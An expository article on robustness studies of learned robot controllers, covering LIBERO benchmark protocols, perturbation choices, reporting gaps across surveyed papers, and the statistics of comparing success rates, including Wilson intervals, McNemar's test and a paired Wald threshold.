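# One-off robustness studies of learned robot controllers, and the shared simulation suites meant to make them reproducible

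## What a robustness study of a robot controller measures

A robustness study of a robot controller measures how much worse the controller performs when conditions change. The experimenter dims the lights, shifts the camera, makes the table more slippery or adds noise to a sensor, then runs the robot again and counts how often it still succeeds. The controllers in these studies learn from recorded examples how to turn camera images into movements, instead of following hand-written rules for a task such as picking up a cup. They can do well on a task and still fail after a change that a person would hardly notice.

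To measure how its controller performs under such changes, a research group can build its own test for a single paper. This one-off study may use changes, ranges and comparisons that match no other group's. The proposed remedy is a shared simulation suite, a public set of simulated tasks with a common way to apply the changes and score the controllers.

### From camera image to success or failure

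Roboticists call a learned controller a policy. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) defines a policy as the function that maps what the robot observes to the action it takes. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which are pretrained on web images and text and then trained to output robot actions. A VLA typically receives one or more camera images, a written instruction and a reading of the robot's joints and gripper, and it outputs a short sequence of future actions, called a chunk. In *NF-VLA* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a chunk is ten actions, each consisting of seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing it. A checkpoint is the saved weights of one trained policy.

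In a simulated test, the policy and the simulator take turns. The simulator tracks the position of every object and joint and draws what the cameras would see. The policy turns those images into actions, and the simulator works out their effects and draws the scene again. The policy described in *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts 16 actions at a time on one widely used benchmark, and the robot executes eight of them before the policy receives new images. This is a closed loop because each action changes what the policy sees next. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that replaying a recorded list of actions would not test the same thing, because it removes the feedback. Checking a policy's error on single images also leaves out the feedback. A dim picture may shift one grasp by a centimetre and leave the bowl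 somewhere the training examples never covered, causing further errors, or the policy may try again and succeed.

An episode, or rollout, is one attempt at a task from a given starting state. In simulation, code called the success checker reads the simulator's state and marks the episode a success or a failure. The success rate is the share of episodes that succeed.

People often judge whether a physical robot has succeeded, and they disagree. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall three members of their team watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The ice went in, but the robot then hesitated over the table and tipped the cup over as it put it down. Two of them judged the episode a failure and one a success. Code would have settled the dispute, but the choice of criterion would have been just as arbitrary. The episode passes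 if the code checks only that the ice is in the sink, and fails if it also checks that the cup is upright.

### The standard LIBERO protocol

One simulated benchmark, LIBERO, supplies a large share of the published scores for VLAs. Jiang and colleagues counted 79 papers that reported results on it in March 2026 alone. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it, in *LIBERO*, for a different purpose, to study robots that learn one task after another and may forget the earlier ones. They made 130 tasks for a simulated robot arm and recorded 50 human demonstrations of each. VLA researchers mostly report on 40 of those tasks, in four suites of ten:

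- LIBERO-Spatial: put a bowl on a plate, where a second, identical bowl differs only in its location.
- LIBERO-Object: pick up and place a different object in each task.
- LIBERO-Goal: the same objects in the same layout, with a different goal each time.
- LIBERO-Long, also called LIBERO-10: longer tasks that chain several steps.

The checker uses a list of true-or-false conditions, such as "the drawer is open" or "the bowl is on the plate". An episode ends in success as soon as all of them hold, and in failure if time runs out first.

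LIBERO has 50 stored starting states for each task. Under the standard protocol, a policy attempts each state once, which makes 500 episodes per suite and 2,000 in all. Deng and colleagues tested their policy this way, and *vla-eval* (2026), which presents software for running many policies on the same benchmarks, uses the same number of episodes. Because the states are fixed, two policies can start from the same ones, and a reader with both sets of records can compare them episode by episode.

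Not every study uses all 50 states of each task. *NS-VLA* (2026) uses the first 20, for a total of 800 episodes. *Harness VLA* (2026) uses ten episodes per task, for a total of 400. The *LIBERO* page in the manual for Hugging Face's LeRobot software also recommends ten per task and describes that as the protocol behind published results. So one LIBERO score may be based on five times as many episodes as another.

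Leading policies now succeed in almost all of these episodes. Deng and colleagues report 1,967 successes in 2,000, or 98.35%. The best published scores that Jiang and colleagues found, excluding policies tuned by reinforcement learning, were 99.8% on Spatial, 100% on Object, 99.5% on Goal and 98.8% on Long. Over 500 episodes, 99.8% is one failure. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA from 2024, averaged 76.5% on the same four suites, which left plenty of room for scores to differ. Very little remains, which is one reason to alter the scenes. On LIBERO-Plus, a perturbed version of the benchmark, the 98.35% checkpoint scored 72.6%.

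### Nominal conditions, perturbations and severity

The nominal condition is the unaltered test, such as standard LIBERO. A perturbation is a deliberate change to the scene, sensors, instruction, robot or physics. A factor of variation is one property that the experimenter can change by itself. LIBERO-Plus covers seven kinds of change: camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background texture, sensor noise and object layout. A severity level is a fixed step in the size of a change, such as turning the camera by 5, 10 or 20 degrees.

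A baseline is another policy that goes through the same tests for comparison. It is easy to confuse with the nominal condition, since experimenters compare results against both. Subtracting a policy's perturbed success rate from its nominal one gives the drop caused by the change. Comparing that drop with the baseline's shows whether the baseline lost less.

In a simulator, the nominal condition is a file that anyone can load, but in a laboratory it can change without anyone planning it. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting arrangements. After someone reorganised the lab, they ran it eight more times from the same four arrangements, and it failed every time. They noticed the change only because they had carefully recorded how the shirt lay at the start of each run.

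### The choices behind "robust to lighting"

A paper's claim that a policy is robust to lighting depends on at least nine choices, and changing any one of them could change the conclusion.

The choice of tasks can affect how large a difference a study finds between policies. Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of policy on top of pretrained models of different sizes. On LIBERO-Spatial, one of the smallest scored 98.8% and the largest 98.6%, but on LIBERO-Goal the same two scored 83.2% and 96.8%. Starting states can matter as much. The shirt-folding policy of Kress-Gazit and colleagues succeeded in 72% of attempts and a rival policy in 80%, but both always succeeded from three of the five starting arrangements and mostly failed from another. An experimenter who gave one policy the easy arrangements and the other the hard ones would have reported a large difference.

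The range of perturbations can also bias a study's results, even when it is chosen for a sensible reason. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports in a footnote that the team informally tried many kinds of change on earlier models, kept those that were easy to set up, and avoided those that would make a large number of starting conditions fail. This is reasonable, because a test that every controller fails can't distinguish between them. But the scores then describe performance only under changes already screened to exclude those that cause widespread failure. The term "lighting" is also ambiguous. It can mean brightening the finished image or moving the lamp, and only moving the lamp changes the shadows.

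Researchers also choose which of the many checkpoints from training to test, and LIBERO has no separate validation set for making that choice. Jiang and colleagues trained a small test policy and scored several of its checkpoints on LIBERO-Long. The best reached 92.4% and the last 88.0%, so selecting the checkpoint by its test score added 4.4 points compared with using the last one. Preprocessing, meaning whatever happens to the images and numbers on their way into and out of the policy, can also weaken a perturbation before it reaches the network. For example, software that evens out image brightness can remove much of a lighting change.

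The result also depends on the baseline, the number of episodes, the success checker and the summary measure. One lucky grasp changes the success rate by ten points in a study with ten episodes, but by only 0.2 points in a study with 500. The summary measure affects how policies compare. If one policy falls from 95% to 76% under dim lighting and another falls from 60% to 48%, the second is more robust by percentage points lost (12 against 19), but the two are equal by relative loss, since each loses a fifth of its successes. Someone choosing a policy for a dim warehouse may care only that the first still succeeds more often.

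### Two laboratories, one policy

In an invented example, laboratories North and South both test policy P under changed lighting. North compares it with Q, an older policy, while South compares it with R, whose developers trained it on images of randomly varied brightness. Both laboratories use the same tasks, starting states and checker, and each success rate below comes from so many episodes that chance has no effect on it.

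| Brightness (nominal = 100%) | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125% | 88% | 64% | 84% |
| 100% | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| 75% | 86% | 60% | 84% |
| 50% | 60% | 26% | 80% |
| 25% | 30% | 10% | 74% |

North tests at 75% and 125% brightness, where P averages 87%, a loss of 3 points, while Q loses 18. North therefore reports that P is robust to lighting. South tests at 25% and 50% brightness, where P averages 45%, a loss of 45 points, while R loses 8, and reports that P is not robust. Neither made a mistake, and each could repeat its experiment and get the same result.

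The range accounts for most of the disagreement, but the choice of baseline alone can change a verdict. If South had used Q, the results would have shown P losing 45 points and Q losing 62, and the verdict on P might well have been favorable. If North had used R, P would have lost more points than R (3 against 1) but still succeeded more often (87% against 84%), so the verdict would have depended on the summary measure. A reader who has only the two papers sees two rows of the table from each, plus the nominal row, and P is the only policy that appears in both papers.

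### Repeating a number, repeating a conclusion, comparing papers

"Reproducible" can mean that another group gets the same number, that it reaches the same conclusion, or that readers can compare results across papers. A study can meet one of these aims without meeting the others.

Repeating a number means running the same checkpoint through the same test and getting the same success rate. Jiang and colleagues distinguish several degrees of this. In the strictest, every simulator state, image and action matches bit for bit. Less strictly, the same episodes succeed and fail, or only the final rate matches, even if different episodes succeeded. For their own claims, they require only that the new run follow the documented protocol and that its result differ from the old one by no more than chance allows. That seems the right standard for most purposes, since a difference in the last decimal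 place does not refute a result, and an exact match would not show that one policy beats another.

Repeating a conclusion is in one way looser than repeating a number and in another way harder. The conclusion "P loses less to dim light than Q does" can hold in another laboratory, on another robot, even if every number is different. It can also fail when the numbers repeat perfectly, as North's would. Hugging Face's page describes a real case that falls between the two aims. Its engineers took a LIBERO model of π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, trained it a little further and tested it with ten episodes per task. They got 97.5%, against the 96.85% that Physical Intelligence had reported, and called the results consistent. Both results do support the conclusion that π0.5 solves nearly all of LIBERO. But the engineers tested a different checkpoint, so the test did not repeat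 the original number. On LIBERO-Long the two scores are 96.0% and 92.4%, so π0.5 would rank above a policy that scored 94% by one score and below it by the other.

Comparing results across papers requires the most agreement in advance, because the papers have to share nearly all nine choices. Even if North and South each published every line of code, a reader would have to run a new experiment to find out whether Q or R is more robust to half brightness. This is usual for tests on physical robots, which Kadam and Parsa describe as specific to each laboratory and "rarely comparable across papers".

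A shared suite is designed for comparison, since it makes most of the choices once for everybody. It also helps people repeat a study's numbers, provided that the study records the settings the suite leaves open. It helps less with repeating conclusions. If ten groups test ten policies on the same suite and find them all robust to lighting, all ten findings depend on a single choice of how dark the room should get.

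## Surveys of published studies: what they test and what they leave out

Several researchers have counted how often published papers report the number of trials per robot and the criterion for success. Most of these papers tested robots in unperturbed conditions. Robustness studies probably report these details no more often, since they have to divide the same robot time among more conditions.

### Trial counts and success criteria

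*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tabulates 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested VLAs and similar policies on physical robots. Most of them ran each policy 10 to 20 times on each task. The OpenVLA paper reports about ten attempts, and Nvidia's GR00T N1 paper reports three with each of five objects. The paper on Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot on wheels, reports 20 attempts for most tasks but only five for cooking a shrimp. None of the 13 papers reports a confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true success rate) or a paired test of the difference between policies. The paper on DROID, a large set of robot recordings, comes closest by mentioning a standard error.

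Thirteen papers is a small sample, and Arkhangelskiy picked well-known systems and gives only rough counts for several of them. The table also supports the case for a statistical method that *PhAIL* introduces. But other groups imitate these papers and use their policies as baselines, so their testing methods matter more than the sample size suggests.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), the largest survey, reviews 113 papers that train or test policies for robot hands with several fingers. Of these, 89 report experiments on a physical robot, but 19 of the 89 omit the number of attempts. Only 70 of the 113 papers give a number, and 24 of those give only a total for the whole experiment. Among papers that give a number per task or condition, the most common is ten.

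Success criteria vary even more. Abuelsamen found a stated criterion in 98 papers, and no two were the same. One paper counts a grasp as successful if the hand holds the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires half a second in simulation. Criteria are most consistent for turning an object within the hand, where many papers accept an error of 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees), a figure taken from an early OpenAI project. Even there the rules differ, because one system measures the error when the policy itself determines that it has finished. These details can change a result a lot. The DexTrack paper scored the same episodes under two sets of thresholds, and the success rate changed by nearly 20 points.

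Most of the papers that give no criterion for success measure something else, such as how far the object turned before it fell. This survey's closest measure of robustness is its count of unfamiliar objects. Forty papers report how many objects unseen in training they tested, and half of those papers used ten or fewer.

Abuelsamen also checked the survey for errors, and the results are a good reason to be careful with all such counts. A language model had helped to take notes on each paper, and the first tally found 34 physical-robot papers that gave no number of attempts. A second check showed that 15 of them had given the number task by task, but the survey's form had room for only a single number. The remaining 19 may still include a few such errors.

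### One benchmark per model

*vla-eval* includes a census of how researchers use simulated benchmarks, which ought to make models easier to compare. An AI agent searched 1,704 papers that cite at least one of 17 benchmarks for results, and a person checked every result it extracted. The census found 657 results for at least 509 models. Of these models, 81% have results on only one benchmark, 6% have results on three or more, and only three models have results on five or more.

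LIBERO's popularity suggests that many papers use the same benchmark, but papers can run different tests under one benchmark's name. SimplerEnv, which simulates some physical robot setups, has three robot configurations whose scores are not comparable. On CALVIN, a benchmark of chained instructions, some papers train a policy in three environments and test it in a fourth, while others train in all four. Some LIBERO papers report four suites and others report five. The census had to define a standard version of each benchmark before ranking anything. It also missed any group that tested only on its own tasks, because it started from papers that cite a benchmark.

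### A test built from one paper's training ranges

Another problem, besides missing numbers, is that a paper can describe a large, careful test that nobody else can use. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained walking policies for TOCABI, a humanoid robot 180 cm tall and about 100 kg. The usual training method, domain randomization, randomly varies simulated properties such as friction, weight and motor strength so that the policy learns to cope with a physical robot that differs from the simulated one. Cha and colleagues instead used small, randomly generated neural networks to add turning forces at the joints during training.

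The study tested robustness by having 2,048 simulated robots walk for 20 seconds at 0.4 m/s, once with the ranges from its domain-randomization training and once with ranges it describes as 10% wider and out-of-distribution. Its own policy succeeded in 99.7% of the first set and 98.4% of the second. The success rate fell from 94.1% to 89.5% for domain randomization and from 82.3% to 77.9% for ERFI, a method that applies random forces during training.

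This comparison is reasonable within the paper, because all three methods were tested under the same conditions and the new method had trained with variation in only one of the properties, the delay between computing an action and carrying it out. But it is hard for another group to add a fourth policy, because "10% wider" is relative to one particular set of ranges. Domain randomization varied the weight of each body part between 0.6 and 1.4 times its normal value, so the wider test runs from 0.56 to 1.44. A policy trained on weights from 0.4 to 1.6 would encounter no unfamiliar weight in this test, while one trained on 0.8 to 1.2 would encounter more than double its usual variation. If the group behind the first policy applied the 10% rule to its own range, it would test weights from 0.34 to 1.66. Both papers could then report success "out of distribution" under quite different conditions.

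Anyone trying to reproduce the test exactly will also find contradictions in the paper. The main text gives a friction test range of 0.7 to 1.3 times normal and describes it as well outside training, but the table of training ranges lists 0.6 to 1.4. An appendix gives the test range as 0.4 to 1.85. A reader can't tell which friction range produced the published success rates, though a configuration file with the values as run would resolve this. The test also varies two controller settings by 55% in each direction, while the widest training scheme in the paper varies them by only 15%.

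### Weights and pushes in other papers

Other humanoid papers test some of the same factors in their own ways. Three add weight to the robot: *FORGE* (2026), *TACT-ful* (2026) and *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025).

| Study | Added weight | Task and setting | Compared with | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FORGE* | 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 kg | Handling objects; physical robot, 20 attempts per weight | No other policy in this test | 100%, 100%, 90%, 90% |
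| *TACT-ful* | 15 or 20 kg at the pelvis, or 10 kg at the wrist | Walking over terrain; simulation | Its own baseline | 50%, 37%, 65% (baseline 38%, 35%, 50%) |
| *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* | 10, 12, 15 and 20 kg | Standing up; simulation | HoST, an earlier method for standing up | 76%, 73%, 60%, 21% (HoST 78%, 61%, 36%, 5%) |

No policy appears in two rows. Two of the studies share a weight, 20 kg, but one robot was walking and the other was getting up from the ground, so comparing 37% with 21% doesn't show which policy is better.

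The studies also differ in how their test weights relate to training. The *FORGE* policy learned from 80 demonstrations at each of the four weights in its test. *TACT-ful* describes 20 kg as close to the edge of its training conditions. Its controller has its largest lead with the weight at the wrist, and its training included forces that imitate a load on an outstretched arm. That training is sensible for a robot that carries things, but the test favors a problem the developers had prepared for.

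The comparison with HoST depends on the range of masses tested. HoST was slightly ahead at 10 kg, but at 20 kg it succeeded about a quarter as often as the newer policy. A study that stopped at 10 kg would have found no advantage for the newer policy. The researchers could make this comparison because they ran HoST's published code in their own simulation.

The papers do not all report pushes in the same unit. *ADP* (2026) suddenly changes the robot's velocity, in steps of 0.5 m/s and from four directions. It reports the largest impulse (mass times change in velocity) at which the robot still succeeds more than 80% of the time, which was 115.5 newton-seconds for its best policy. *LocoWM* (2026) reports force in newtons, including pushes of 150 N from eight directions, and a reader would need the duration of each push to calculate the impulse. It counts a robot that stays upright but drops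 its payload as a failure. In *Booster Lab* (2026), a 10 kg ball released from a height of 1.3 m hits a physical robot with an estimated impulse of up to about 50 newton-seconds, which is roughly all the momentum the ball can gain from that drop.

*Workhorse* (2026) pushes a simulated humanoid while it moves boxes. An episode succeeds if the robot places three boxes within 120 seconds without falling. Over 100 episodes, the pushes lowered the success rate from 77% to 64%. Most of the comparison systems in that test are the same system with one part removed. This is a good way to find out which parts matter, but it provides little information about other groups' robots.

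One-off tests were common before these humanoid papers. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier papers on robust reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to cope with disturbances. One of those papers used five tasks, one eight and one nine, while another tested only packing boxes into a bin. Each paper typically studied one type of disturbance, such as false sensor readings, altered actions or a changed environment. Gu and colleagues warn that such tests can fit the algorithm they accompany too closely. Their list is a set of examples from a paper introducing a new benchmark, so it is much weaker evidence than a systematic count, though the humanoid papers fit the same description.

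### The 2024 recommendations and practice since

In September 2024, Kress-Gazit and colleagues published advice that covers most of these gaps. They recommend that researchers write down exactly what counts as success before they start, and have somebody else score the attempts. Researchers should alternate the policies within one session, without telling the scorer which one is running, and use image overlays to match the starting scenes. The report should include the number of attempts, the success rate, a statistical analysis, the starting conditions and a description of the failures. It should also state whether the starting conditions were meant to resemble the training data or depart from it. This last item may be the most useful for robustness studies, because it would make the differences between *FORGE* and the study by Cha and colleagues easy to see.

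Their own example shows why it is useful to describe failures. Two policies succeeded in putting an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 attempts, respectively. In most of its seven failures, the first policy failed to grasp the bar or dropped it. The second picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it put the bar somewhere else or moved away from the tray. The two policies therefore need different repairs despite their similar success rates.

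Practice has changed only a little since then. Abuelsamen found that about two thirds of the papers on robot hands from 2025 onward state a number of attempts, compared with three fifths of earlier ones, but the number of attempts has not grown. Arkhangelskiy's table provides limited evidence on this point because eight of its 13 papers came out before the recommendations and another came out only a month after them. None of the five later papers reports a confidence interval or a paired test.

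Arkhangelskiy names one clear exception, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. Its team made 50 physical and 200 simulated attempts per condition, alternated the policies blind and tested the differences statistically. The team worked at the Toyota Research Institute, as did Kress-Gazit and colleagues, whose advice the study follows.

Some recent papers follow parts of the advice. They are more candid about small samples than earlier papers were, but their samples are no larger. *When Does Legacy Data Start to Help?* (2026) defines success precisely, with time limits, and treats a drop in performance as real only if it passes a statistical test. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a confidence interval for every possible score, but each score comes from ten trials, so five successes give an interval of 24% to 76%. *NoTVLA* (2025) omits intervals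 to keep its tables compact, but warns that its physical results, with 20 attempts per task, have wide intervals and serve only as "deployment sanity checks".

### When a bespoke test is the right one

Some questions can only be answered with a test that no suite contains. Cha and colleagues suspected that domain randomization could not prepare a robot for physical effects missing from the simulator's list of adjustable properties. To check, they added springs, which none of the policies had encountered in training, to the simulated joints and commanded the robot to walk at 0.8 m/s. The domain-randomization policies from all three training runs stopped or collapsed. The ERFI policies reached 0.06 m/s and those from the new method 0.36 m/s. They also tested the physical robot on a gym mat 6 cm thick, where every domain-randomization policy fell and every policy from the new method kept walking.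 Domain randomization had lost only 4.6 points in the test with wider ranges, so a suite made of familiar factors could easily have failed to show how fragile it was.

None of the seven papers on robot evaluation in Abuelsamen's collection uses a hand with several fingers. Advice based on two-finger grippers leaves out problems such as simulated fingers sinking into the object they hold, which can keep the object from falling and so raise the success rate. Bench2Dex is a simulated suite for two-handed tasks, but its developers have not calibrated its models of hands and touch against matching physical hardware.

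A company that wants to use a robot in one place also has little reason to care about average performance under someone else's conditions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues encourage researchers to choose measures that suit the task and setting. A factory may want the same motion every time, while people who work beside a robot may prefer smooth movement.

If the makers of a one-off test release its exact values and code, and include at least one policy that other groups can run, the next paper can build on the result, as happened with HoST. A suite can later adopt the test if it exposes a common weakness.

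### What reading papers cannot settle

When a survey finds that a result is hard to check or compare, it has not shown that the result is wrong. Abuelsamen cautions that the missing information found in the survey limits comparison but does not imply that an experiment failed to meet its aims. A policy that succeeded in nine of ten attempts may be excellent even if the paper gives no uncertainty interval and defines success vaguely.

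A detailed paper can also be inaccurate. Abuelsamen compared 63 papers with their released code and found that eight include a statement about training that the code contradicts. One of them, PhysHOI, lists a weight for errors in an object's rotation, but the released code fixes that error at zero, so the weight has no effect, and readers could not tell this from the paper alone.

In *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Lynnerup, Nolling and colleagues (2019) repeated an earlier paper's experiments on a robot arm that learns to reach for points. The earlier paper had reported a single average score for each setting. Lynnerup and colleagues ran ten of the best settings ten times each and got a lower average than reported for nine of them. Luck had probably raised the original scores, since these settings were the top five of the 30 tried for each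 algorithm. After about 300 hours of robot time, they concluded that one run is not a representative sample of what an algorithm can do, though they did not call the original work irreproducible.

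## What the statistics of success rates allow

A policy that succeeds in 12 of 20 episodes has an observed success rate of 60%. Its true rate, the share of successes over an endless run of similar episodes, could be much higher or lower. Most tests on physical robots use only 10 to 20 episodes per task, so this uncertainty is often large enough to change which policy seems better.

### The interval around one success rate

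The Wilson interval, a confidence interval that suits small samples, contains every true rate p that could plausibly have produced the observed share p̂. If episodes are independent, the observed share over n of them varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). The interval keeps each p that lies within z standard deviations of p̂, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for p gives its two ends:

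$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If researchers repeated an experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

For 12 successes in 20, the Wilson interval runs from 38.7% to 78.1%. *SuperSuit* (2026), a study of ways to collect robot demonstrations, reports this interval for one of its results. For 16 successes in 20, it runs from 58.4% to 91.9%. The two intervals overlap a lot, but overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference, so the difference needs its own interval. Newcombe's method, which Jiang and colleagues use for drops in success, calculates one from the two Wilson intervals. Here it runs from −8 to +44 percentage points, so the policy with 16 successes could be far better or slightly worse. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.30, meaning that two equally good policies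 would differ by at least this much about 30% of the time. This is above the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance.

An inconclusive difference between two policies doesn't show that they are equally good, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Physical AI*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between success rates of 60% and 80%, an experimenter needs about 80 episodes per policy. For 60% against 70%, Gao and colleagues put the number at about 356, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the episodes needed.

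*RoboLab* (2026), which presents a simulated benchmark, uses ten episodes per task and gives a margin of about ±30 points for a single task near a 50% success rate. It recommends at least 100 episodes per task to distinguish policies that differ by less than ten points. With 100 episodes, the margin is ±10 points for one policy's success rate and about ±14 for the difference between two policies. That is still too few episodes for this comparison unless the experimenter pairs them or combines many tasks.

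A perfect score is also compatible with a true success rate well below 100%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* gives a Wilson interval of 72% to 100% for 10 successes in 10 trials. For 20 successes in 20 trials, Gao and colleagues report a lower bound of 83.2% from an exact method.

All these intervals account only for random variation between episodes. *SuperSuit* trained each policy once, tested three checkpoints and reported the best. It acknowledges that this choice raises its scores and that its intervals don't include the effect. Training the same policy again could give a different success rate, and running more episodes with the old checkpoint would not reveal that.

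### Comparing losses takes four estimates

Researchers often use robustness studies to test whether one policy's success rate falls less than another's. Suppose a perturbation reduces policy A's success rate from 90% to 60% and policy B's from 75% to 55%. A loses 30 points and B loses 20. B's apparent 10-point advantage depends on four estimated rates, each with its own error.

When estimates are independent, their variances add, even if the rates themselves are subtracted. *SHAPE* (2026), a study of robot hands that learn from recordings of people, uses this rule to compare two policies: it divides the gap between their scores by the square root of the sum of their variances. For a difference between two losses, the sum has four terms. With 20 episodes per policy and condition, the standard error is

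$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1+0.6\times0.4+0.75\times0.25+0.55\times0.45}{20}}\approx 0.196$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 38 points around a difference of 10. By the same approximation, the margin is 21 points for A's perturbed rate alone and 31 for the gap between the two perturbed rates. An 80% chance of detecting the 10-point difference in losses would require about 600 episodes for each policy in each condition, or 2,400 in all. Each further perturbation would add 1,200.

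A simulator can run that many episodes, but few laboratories can do so on a physical robot. Stopping early when the answer is clear would save effort, but an ordinary test doesn't allow it, because checking the results repeatedly and stopping at a favorable moment produces too many false discoveries. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) introduces a test that stays valid under early stopping and can also give credit for partial progress. In the best case, it needed 70% fewer episodes than standard fixed-size tests.

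Arkhangelskiy instead tests whether policies differ in how long they take to succeed. With 25 to 30 episodes per object, this test separated two pairs of closely matched policies that success rates at fixed time limits could not reliably separate. But it detects any difference between the distributions of times, so it can distinguish two policies even when neither is better overall. One policy, ACT, ranked third by average time but first by how often it beat a human operator's time.

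### Three measures of robustness

Researchers can summarise the same pair of rates in three ways:

- Success under perturbation is the perturbed success rate itself.
- Percentage points lost is the nominal rate minus the perturbed rate.
- Share of nominal success retained is the perturbed rate divided by the nominal rate.

The table applies them to A and B and to three real policies. Jiang and colleagues tested the real policies on a simulated block-stacking task, first in its usual form and then with the blocks starting on top of other blocks instead of on the tabletop. They ran each policy for 288 episodes in each condition.

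| Policy | Nominal success | Success under perturbation | Points lost | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 90% | 60% | 30 | 67% |
| B (invented) | 75% | 55% | 20 | 73% |
| X-VLA | 59.7% | 31.3% | 28.5 | 52% |
| DB-MemVLA | 44.8% | 27.4% | 17.4 | 61% |
| CogACT-Base | 20.8% | 22.2% | −1.4 | 107% |

A succeeds more often than B under perturbation, but B loses fewer points and retains a larger share of its success. X-VLA and DB-MemVLA show the same pattern. CogACT-Base looks the most robust of the real policies by points lost and by share retained, although it fails almost four times in five. It had few points to lose because its success rate was already low without perturbation, and a policy that always failed would lose none.

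Even with 288 episodes, chance could explain much of the difference between X-VLA and DB-MemVLA. X-VLA's lead under perturbation is 3.8 points, with a margin of error of about 7. The difference in points lost is 11.1, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 22.1, which barely excludes zero. The difference in share retained is not significant. These calculations also treat the episodes as independent, but the nominal test used only 24 starting states, each repeated 12 times.

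The right measure depends on the purpose. A buyer may care only about success under perturbation, but someone asking whether a training method protects against dim light needs a measure of loss. Ideally, they would compare policies with similar nominal rates, because a higher rate can fall further. Readers can calculate all three measures if a paper gives both rates and the number of episodes.

### The mix of severity levels

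A perturbed success rate is usually an average over several severity levels, so it depends on how many episodes the experimenter runs at each. Suppose A's 60% and B's 55% come from equal numbers of mild and severe episodes, with A succeeding in 84% of the mild ones and 36% of the severe ones, and B in 65% and 45%. If three quarters of the episodes were severe, A would average 48% and B 50%. B would then lead on all three measures, although neither policy had changed. A has the higher average only if about a third or more of the episodes are mild.

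In Arkhangelskiy's physical tests, the ranking of two policies similarly depends on the mix of camera positions. With the camera on the same side as the target bin, the completion rate was 57.8% for GR00T and 51.1% for OpenPI, a version of π0.5. With the camera on the opposite side, another bin partly blocked the view, and the rates were 35.6% and 45.0%. If each position made up half of the episodes, OpenPI would lead by 48.1% to 46.7%. If 70% of the episodes had the clearer view, GR00T would lead by 51.1% to 49.3%. None of Arkhangelskiy's tests could separate the two policies overall, so either ranking could be due to chance, but a larger sample would not remove the dependence on the mix.

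Even if a shared suite fixes the mix of levels for every paper, readers can reweight the results only if the paper reports them for each level.

### Counting the episodes where policies disagree

The calculations so far treat the two policies' episodes as unrelated. When both policies start from the same states, an experimenter can pair their outcomes by starting state. Pairs in which both succeed or both fail don't help show which policy is better, so McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which one succeeds and the other fails. If the policies are equally good, each should succeed in about half of those.

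*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) uses this test to find out which parts of a robot system matter, running five matched episodes on each of 20 tasks. The complete system beat the baseline by 28 percentage points, but the effects of some individual parts were too uncertain to support strong claims.

Small improvements are hard to judge. Suppose success on 100 matched episodes rises from 19% to 25%, with eight episodes gained and two lost. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.109, so the improvement isn't significant. Treating the two sets of episodes as independent would give about 0.30, which makes the evidence look weaker than it is.

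The strength of the evidence for a rise from 19% to 25% depends on how many episodes changed outcome in each direction, which the two percentages don't show. If six episodes went from failure to success and none went the other way, the p-value would be 0.03. If 20 went from failure to success and 14 went the other way, it would be about 0.4.

### When a new record is significant

Jiang and colleagues worked out what can still be inferred when papers publish only overall scores. They use a paired Wald test, which divides the net number of episodes gained by an estimate of how much that number would vary by chance. Suppose a benchmark has T tasks with S starting states each, and a new policy achieves L more successes in total than the previous record holder. For each task t, let s<sub>t</sub> be the number of episodes in which the policies disagree and d<sub>t</sub> the new policy's net gain.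 The test statistic is

$$Z=\frac{L}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{S\,s_t-d_t^2}{S-1}}}$$

The new policy is significantly better at the 5% level if Z exceeds 1.645 in a one-sided test, which is a test only for improvement. Calculating the variation separately within each task keeps consistent differences between tasks from counting as noise.

Readers can work out L from the published scores, but not the sum under the square root. Jiang and colleagues therefore find the smallest and largest values that this sum could have, given the two scores. The smallest value gives a lower threshold, and if the gap is below it, the improvement is not significant for any possible set of episode results. The largest value gives an upper threshold, and if the gap reaches it, the improvement is significant for every possible set. Between the two thresholds, significance depends on episode results that the reader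 doesn't have.

Take ten tasks with 50 episodes each, as in one LIBERO suite. The most favorable case for the new policy is that it loses no episode that the old one won and makes all its gains on a single task. The sum is then (50L − L²)/49, and the improvement is significant if

$$L>1.645\sqrt{\frac{50L-L^2}{49}}$$

The right-hand side is 1.65 for a gain of one episode and 2.30 for a gain of two, so neither gain is enough. For a gain of three it is 2.79, and the condition holds. The lower threshold is therefore three episodes in 500, or 0.6 percentage points.

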